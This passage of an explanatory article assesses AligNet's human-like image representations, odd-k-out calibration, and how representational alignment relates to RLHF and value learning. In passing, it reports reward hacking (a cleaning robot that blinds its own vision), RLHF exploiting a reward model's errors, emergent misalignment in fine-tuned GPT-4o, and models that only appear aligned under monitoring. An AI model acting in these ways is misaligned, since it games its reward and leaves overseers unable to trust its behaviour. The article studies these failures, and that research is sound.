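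Ordinary training encourages overconfidence because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises, even when the answer is already right. Odd-*k*-out training weakens this effect because the same image can belong to the matching pair in one set and be the odd one out in another, where a high score for its class counts against the right answer.

The paper's first theorem shows the effect in a case with two classes, A and B. Nearly all the images look the same and are labelled A or B equally often, so the best prediction for them is 50% for each class. A very small share of the images look different and are always labelled A. Ordinary training would push the model's confidence in A for these rare images towards 100%.

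Under odd-*k*-out training, a set that contains a rare image almost always contains just one, alongside two common images. The rare image is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. In two of them it belongs to the pair, so the right answer is A. In the third it is the odd one out, so the right answer is B. The common images favour neither class and add nothing to the totals, which leaves the rare image's scores to determine the prediction. If $p$ is the probability that they give to A, training minimises

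$$-2\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2/p = 1/(1-p)$, so $p = 2/3$. The model's prediction remains uncertain for a kind of image that is rare in its training data, even though every example had the same label.

That caution is useful if the few labels are wrong or unrepresentative. But if every such image really is an A, the model will be right every time while stating only 67% confidence, so it will be poorly calibrated because it is underconfident. The authors accept that whether such caution is desirable depends on the application, but argue that safety-critical systems should often err towards uncertainty.

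The experiments trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The researchers varied the amount of training data, and in some runs they gave three classes 90% of it. The paper shows expected calibration error only in plots. When the classes were balanced, odd-*k*-out had the lowest error of all the methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and it also had the lowest on unbalanced MNIST. Elsewhere it matched label smoothing or did slightly worse. Label smoothing is an older method that trains a model towards slightly less than 100% confidence.

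The authors do give figures for accuracy and for a calibration measure of their own. This compares the model's average loss with the average loss it would have if its stated probabilities were correct. The gap between the two is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. These are the averages for balanced classes:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, odd-*k*-out (%) | Gap, ordinary | Gap, odd-*k*-out |
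|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.34 | 93.62 | 0.189 | 0.073 |
| FashionMNIST | 81.05 | 81.49 | 0.455 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.84 | 57.63 | 0.330 | 0.116 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.72 | 35.11 | 0.708 | 0.314 |

Odd-*k*-out more than halves the gap on every dataset and is slightly more accurate. With balanced classes, the paper's table shows a smaller gap for focal loss on MNIST (0.044) and for label smoothing on CIFAR-100 (0.236), although the authors write that odd-*k*-out has the smallest gap in every balanced setting. With unbalanced classes, odd-*k*-out ranks first on MNIST and fourth of seven on the other three datasets.

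The result depends on the odd image. When the researchers removed it and trained on pairs alone, the gap on balanced CIFAR-10 rose from 0.116 to 0.657.

None of this shows that human-likeness improves calibration. Odd-*k*-out learning uses the format of a psychology task, but its right answers come from class labels, not human judgements. It also treats all classes as equally different, so confusing a dog with a wolf counts the same as confusing it with a truck. The odd-*k*-out paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that an objective reflecting broader similarities might do better. AligNet has such an objective, but without a calibration error for AligNet, we can't tell whether it improves calibration.

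### Evidence beyond AligNet

In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths used information theory to predict a U-shaped relation between human-likeness and few-shot learning, then confirmed it in 491 vision models. Models that matched people very well or very badly learned better from a few examples than those in between. The most human-like models were also more robust to distribution shift and to natural images that fool models. They conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

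This supports the *Nature* group's general claim, with two reservations. The 491 models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human-likeness as well as UnaligNet can. The U-shape also implies that making a very unhuman model slightly more human-like could make it worse at learning from few examples.

*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing cause and effect. The team, which included Muttenthaler, fine-tuned models directly on human similarity judgements about image triplets. The models got better at counting objects, outlining them, estimating depth and retrieving matching images, and mostly kept their performance on other tasks. Direct fine-tuning on human choices can therefore work, even though it failed with THINGS. But these judgements were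 more about visual resemblance, such as layout and camera angle, than about the broad categories that models learn from AligNet.

Other researchers have studied the reverse question of whether robust models are human-like. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) covers 17 models that rank highly for resistance to deliberate attacks. On 1,008 test images, they agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements, against a human ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%. The more robust of these models did not match people better. So a model can become robust to attacks without becoming very human-like, but this leaves open whether making it more human-like would make it more robust.

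Outside groups don't seem to have tested AligNet yet. The *Nature* group has released its training code and retrained models, so others could measure the models' calibration error or build an UnaligNet model and run it on BREEDS and ImageNet-A.

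## How the approach compares with training on behaviour, and what it leaves out of AI alignment

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue aims that people endorse. AligNet has the narrower goal of aligning a model's similarity judgements, which its creators hope will help with the larger task. Their preprint lists "AI alignment" as its first keyword, but the *Nature* version lists "Computational science" and "Human behaviour" instead. In *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues write that their principle, a focus on how human concepts relate at several scales, "may contribute to the more general problem" of human-aligned AI. They also mention concerns about the safety of deployed systems and offer their method as a way to reduce some failures. Lampinen and Greff similarly call the work a step towards "more robust and reliable AI systems" and add that more alignment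 work remains.

### One safety problem out of five

For the conceptual side of those safety concerns, the preprint cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). That paper sets out five ways in which a machine-learning system can cause accidents, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
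- **Reward hacking:** its reward is for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Oversight:** it should bin sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift:** it has never met a pet before, and washes one with soap.

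The AligNet experiments test only the last of these, and only partly. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well on new kinds of data most of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A are relevant to performance, but detecting errors depends on calibration, which the group has not reported for AligNet.

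The other four problems mostly concern systems that act, whereas the models in these experiments turn pictures into vectors. Even in a system that acts, better concepts would not prevent reward hacking. A robot that understood "mess" exactly as people do would still gain by disabling its vision if it were rewarded for finding no messes.

Side effects are a more promising case. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising the robot according to how far it moves its surroundings from their original state. They warn that such a penalty may depend heavily on how the system represents that state, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing. A human-like representation might treat a broken vase as a big change and a moving shadow as a small one. The AligNet group reports no experiment testing this, and ImageNet photographs differ greatly from the changing state of an office.

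### Two ways to learn from human choices

The best-known way to align language models works on their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The first model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula for the chance that a person prefers output *a* to output *b* is

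$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%.

AligNet's softmax over similarities is the same formula with three options instead of two. In the fox, cat and starfish example, leaving out the third pair would raise the probability for fox and cat from 0.71 to 0.82, the same as for the two answers above. Both methods fit a model to a limited set of human comparisons, then use it in place of people to train another model on more judgements than people could supply.

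| | Human feedback | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| People judge | which output is better | which of three images fits least |
| Stand-in for people | reward model | teacher |
| Trained model learns to | produce high-scoring outputs | match the teacher's probabilities |
| Loss acts on | outputs | similarities between vectors |

Both methods learn from human behaviour, since odd-one-out choices are behaviour too. They differ in where the loss is applied. A loss on outputs doesn't determine how the model computes them. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2025), a survey Unterthiner co-wrote with Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and others, compares this to the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same list by different steps.

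The hidden difference can matter a great deal when the model meets inputs unlike its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer-security class, although the code was still insecure. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, so it does not settle whether RLHF has the same problem, but it does show how little the outputs alone determine what a model learns.

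The effects of a loss on representations might spread more predictably than those of training on behaviour, but AligNet doesn't establish that. Its effects also went beyond its human data, unexpectedly improving fine-grained accuracy.

RLHF pushes a model towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates, which is reward hacking again. An AligNet student will copy its teacher's mistakes, but its training doesn't reward it for finding them.

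AligNet also requires little new human effort. It uses the existing THINGS dataset, and once the researchers have fitted the teacher, training a new student requires no more human answers. Developers can reuse a reward model too, but they may need new ratings as the trained model changes and its outputs drift away from the ones that people rated.

Human feedback covers a much wider range of behaviour, since people can rate a summary, a refusal or a piece of medical advice. AligNet's human data contain no information about what people want a system to do.

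Neither method makes a model easy to check. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that monitoring outputs can't reliably distinguish a model that will stay aligned from one that only appears aligned in a limited test. Researchers can also examine representations, but similarity scores depend mainly on the features that change the vectors most. According to the survey, a feature can matter just as much to a system's computations while changing the vectors very little. A model could therefore do well on odd-one-out triplets while its decisions depend on a feature that barely affects its score.

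### Do shared concepts have to come first?

A more ambitious argument for human-like representations is that a system can't learn people's values until it shares their concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues make this argument in general terms in *Concept Alignment* (2024). Rane and Sucholutsky, with others, had already tested a version of it in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023).

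That test uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out what someone wants from what they do. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way through will conclude that she prefers fast food.

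The standard observer infers only her rewards $R$ from her path $\zeta$. The improved one also infers $\tilde T$, her own understanding of how she can move around the city:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Rane and colleagues compared the standard and improved observers in three small grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some shortcuts. One simulated walker preferred pink but did not know about the shortcuts, so it could reach pink in only one maze. The standard observer confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the improved one correctly inferred pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% answered correctly in this case and at least 98% did in the other three. The improved observer's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, against 0.76 for the standard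 one, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

The cost of ignoring $\tilde T$ can be large. If $T$ is how the city really works, the gap in performance between the two approaches is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The last factor is the largest mismatch between the true and the imagined results of an action $a$ in a situation $s$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction is 90 times the largest reward, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 9,900 times. In the worst case, a small misunderstanding can therefore have a large effect when future rewards carry a lot of weight.

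The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The successful observer models what Alice believes, including her mistake, but it doesn't have to share the mistake and would be a worse guide to the city if it did. AligNet gives a model one human-like arrangement of concepts, which doesn't show what a particular person has failed to notice.

### Learning values from similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) use a notion of alignment much closer to AligNet's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people, 20 per scale, rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

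The learner was a simple statistical model that used fixed similarities between actions, taken from a language model. It trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds. In each round it picked one action from a random selection of ten, and its reward was the human rating of that action plus some noise. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

Learners with more human-like similarities chose better among the new actions. For morality, human-likeness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with average reward and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Reward rose with human-likeness on nine of the ten scales. The exception was the difficulty of an action, which Wynn and colleagues think varies too much with a person's own abilities.

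The results during practice, which bear on safe exploration, were weaker. The correlation with reward for morality was 0.36, and the more human-like learners made slightly more immoral choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra immoral choices fell just below the cut-off of 50, and that these learners made far fewer severely immoral choices.

In a control experiment that based similarities on the length of each description, the learner made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds with new actions, compared with 18 when it used the human similarities.

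Wynn and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically. In a simple case with two rated actions, the learner's prediction for a new one is

$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_0+y_1)}{v+d}$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two ratings, $c$ is the new action's similarity to each rated action, $d$ is the similarity between the rated ones, and $v$ is their variance. Take two thefts with ratings of −2 and −3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and let $v = 1$ and $d = 0.8$ (invented numbers). If the learner gives a third theft a similarity of 0.8 to the others, it predicts −2.2. If it gives a similarity of only 0.2, it predicts −0.6, and the theft looks almost harmless.

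The same formula shows why human-like similarities do not protect against bad aims. Reversing the signs of the ratings also reverses the prediction. A learner rewarded for stealing would generalise to new kinds of theft just as efficiently, because the similarities help it learn whatever it is rewarded for.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models, including GPT-4o, choose actions directly. The correlation between human-likeness and reward was only 0.10, because almost all the models did well. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, presumably because they had been trained on human preferences. Behavioural training had left little for more human-like representations to add on this task, though they might add more on a harder one.

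Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment. The survey makes an even weaker claim, even though Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths are among its authors. It states that representational alignment is "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs, nor will it guarantee them". In the survey's preprint, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) add that more human-like representations do not always improve performance or make behaviour more aligned, and cite the U-shaped result as an example.

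These positions are compatible. Two systems can give the same answers using different concepts, but inferring what someone wants from their choices requires some model of how they see the situation. Sucholutsky and colleagues still regard representational alignment as a useful complement to behavioural methods, partly because they doubt that RLHF can achieve value alignment by itself. Representational alignment might, for instance, prepare a model for representation engineering, in which researchers find the dimensions of a model's representations associated with honesty and adjust them directly. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider literature, also expects a combination of methods, with regular monitoring for as long as a system is in use.

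### From images to language

Muttenthaler and colleagues, who created AligNet, conjecture that language models have a similar weakness to vision models, because learning to predict the next word mostly teaches a model to tell likely words apart and does much less to teach it how likely words relate to unlikely ones. They report no experiment on text.

Wynn and colleagues ran a small test of the general idea by moving each language model's similarities step by step towards the human ones. The learner improved on every measure for every model. But this changed only a table of similarities among 50 actions, not the language model itself.

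In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The loss was applied to the model's outputs, but its internal representations also came to match human brain activity more closely. Training on behaviour can evidently make representations more human-like without a loss that targets them directly. However, the study aimed to predict people's choices, so it provides little evidence about whether the model became more reliable or safer.

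### Which human, and how much of the model

A model can also match people well on the usual tests while having many features that people don't share. Most comparisons with the brain measure how well a model's features predict the brain's responses. Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto has added the opposite test, "reverse predictivity", which measures how well brain responses predict the model's features. Models that do well on the usual test can contain many features that brain responses don't predict. Odd-one-out accuracy has a similar limitation, because a model can score well even if it has many features that people don't use.

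*MAME*, a study that compares vision networks with people's perception, found that the two agreed on high-level image features but not on low-level visual processing. AligNet probably leaves most of the low-level mismatch in place, since it changes a network's early layers least.

Muttenthaler and colleagues list three limits of their work. Their models ignore context and more complex relations among concepts. People's representations may differ between individuals and cultures. And human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match with it may not be desirable.

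Variation between people is a bigger problem for values than for photographs. AligNet's soft targets record how answers to a triplet would probably split, but not why. If 60% of people are sure of one answer and 40% are sure of another, the target can look the same as if everyone were undecided. That does little harm when the question is whether a cart goes with a canoe or a dog. On a moral question, a system that treated deep disagreement as general uncertainty would misrepresent what both sides believe.

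Training a model to match human representations also requires choosing which people it should match. The moral ratings in Wynn and colleagues' study came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the study warns against using its data to certify a model as safe or moral. Sucholutsky and colleagues list this choice of people among the risks of representational alignment because it can build in unintended biases. They add that more human-like systems could make AI-generated text and video harder to detect.

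Even when people agree, copying their judgments can be a mistake. Most people would group a melanoma with a harmless mole that looks like it, but a model for diagnosing skin cancer has to distinguish them.
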